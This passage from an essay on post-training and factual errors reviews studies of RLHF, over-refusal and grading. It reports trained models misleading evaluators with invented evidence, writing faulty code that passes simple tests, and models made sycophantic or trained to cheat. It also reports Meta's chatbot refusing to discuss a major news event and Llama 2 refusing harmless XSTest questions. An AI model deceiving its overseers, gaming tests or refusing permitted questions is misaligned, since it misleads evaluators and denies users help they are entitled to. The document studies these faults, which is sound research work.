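People may also reward a wrong answer because they fail to notice that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training can make people more likely to miss errors. In the main task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. The trained models defended their choices with invented or selective evidence. In a programming task, they learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

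A later attempt to reproduce the result casts serious doubt on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code. It cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases they lacked the information needed to answer, and it gave the reward models none of the story. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

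The three researchers repeated the experiment for one of the two reward models, using full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Training raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original team told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack time to check everything.

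The 2024 figures do not show what ordinary RLHF does to a model that can find the right answer, but they may fairly represent training on questions that neither the model nor the rater can check. Questions about recent news are often of this kind. A rater who compares two answers about yesterday's election without looking it up is in much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the story. The simplest precaution is to give both raters and the model access to the relevant articles.

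### Rules that cover too much or too little

Early reports of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 were confused, and some claimed that the attack had never happened. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, explains that Meta programmed its chatbot to respond to questions about the shooting by saying it could not provide any information. This rule, which Meta used instead of training, prevented some false answers but also prevented correct ones, and users complained that the chatbot was refusing to discuss a major event. Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, admitted that the company should have updated the responses sooner.

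The rule also let some questions through. In a small number of cases, the chatbot "continued to provide incorrect answers", sometimes asserting that the shooting had not happened. The word "continued" suggests that these denials were the original error and that the new error was the refusal to answer. Kaplan does not say that the rule caused the denials. As with the later denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture, the chatbot's training data ended before the event.

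In the same week, a second rule at Meta went wrong in a simpler way. Someone edited a photograph of Trump with his fist raised, making the Secret Service agents around him appear to smile. Fact-checkers correctly labelled the edited version as altered, and Meta's software searched for copies to label too. It also labelled the genuine photograph because the two were so similar. Requiring a closer match would have prevented that mistake, but the software would have missed more copies of the altered picture. Text filters involve the same trade-off between labelling genuine material by mistake and missing false material.

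Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can similarly make it refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this with *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38 percent and partly refused another 22 percent. It refused less often without the system prompt that Meta recommended, so the prompt caused some of the refusals. GPT-4 refused far fewer questions, so a developer can make a model cautious without making it this unhelpful. These models are old, and the questions are designed to provoke over-refusal, so the figures do not show how often people met it in normal use.

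A correction for outdated news could also cause over-refusal, if a model trained to say "I am not sure" when asked about New York's mayor starts giving the same reply to questions it used to answer correctly. A test that counts only wrong answers would show this as an improvement.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The opposite problem arises when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns it zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no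 credit for expressing uncertainty and the tenth gave only some. Developers compete on such scores, so they have a reason to prefer the version of a model that guesses.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If t is the confidence required before the model should answer, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

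$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it costs 3.

The difference shows in the example where the model gave "Eric Adams" as New York's mayor with probability 0.92, "I am not sure" with 0.08 and "Zohran Mamdani" with one in a million. Suppose the right name earns 1 point and "I am not sure" earns 0. With β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal result of training gives the following:

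| Points for the outdated name | Probability of "Eric Adams" after training | Probability of "I am not sure" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| −3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

When the training does not penalize mistakes, the model gives the outdated answer as often as before. It hardly ever produces the right name, and the score does not distinguish between being wrong and being unsure.

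A penalty helps only if the model can tell what it knows. In the FinDendro test, GPT-5 often denied knowledge it had. If a model like that learned to decline whenever it rated itself unsure, users would lose many correct answers. The penalty also requires a grader who knows the right answer, so it cannot correct errors about events the grader has not heard of.

### Post-training that reduces errors

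Post-training often lowers the number of factual errors. Some of this improvement comes from models recalling or working out more answers, rather than declining more questions. Both changes reduce errors, but declining more questions does not increase the number of right answers. Telling them apart therefore requires counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

In the recall experiment by Yang and colleagues, the models' share of right answers rose, which abstaining more could not have caused. In the rerun of the story experiment, the model had to choose one of two options, so when its right answers rose from 49 to 72 percent, its wrong answers fell by about the same amount. However, that model was given the story, so the training improved its reading and reasoning rather than its stored knowledge. The fall in InstructGPT's rate of invented information was also measured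 on tasks that supplied a text.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models, published alongside Kalai and colleagues' paper, show the other pattern. The models answered without web search.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The newer model made about a third as many errors, almost entirely because it declined half of the questions, and it gave slightly fewer right answers. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank it below the older model, even though it would mislead users far less often. The comparison shows that a developer can release a model with far fewer errors and little loss of right answers. It does not prove that a particular correction caused the drop in errors, because the two models may differ in more than their post-training.

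Post-training can also protect a model from a fault that other training would make worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied methods that train a model to give similar answers to related questions or across repeated attempts, mostly using its own output as training data. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. But a model can be consistently wrong, so the researchers examined whether the training would strengthen existing faults.

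The researchers first made models sycophantic by training each one, on about 20 examples, to confirm a user's answer to an arithmetic problem when the answer was right. Many models then also confirmed wrong answers. After the researchers applied consistency training, the rate of wrong confirmations rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 0.2 points in the Instruct version, which Meta had already post-trained as a chat model. Each figure is an average of 25 runs covering five methods.

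Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects against this rise in sycophancy. This is good evidence against the idea that post-training always makes models more inclined to agree. But the figures are changes during one kind of further training, in models the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, so they do not show how often either version flatters ordinary users. The Instruct version also differs from the base model in all of Meta's post-training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. The protection did not extend to other faults. Consistency training reduced cheating on tests by about the same amount in both versions, 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the Instruct model.

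The consistency methods reduced some faults but increased others. One method trains a model's internal numbers to stay the same when a prompt contains a misleading cue. It reduced cheating by 55 points in models trained to cheat, but raised sycophancy by 19 points in models trained to be sycophantic. Earlier researchers had found that it reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers each model gives without the cue. An ordinary model's answers are mostly honest, so the training reinforces honesty, whereas a sycophantic model's answers are often already sycophantic. The same correction can therefore help one model and harm another. They recommend repeating the safety tests after every round of such training, even on models that have already had RLHF.
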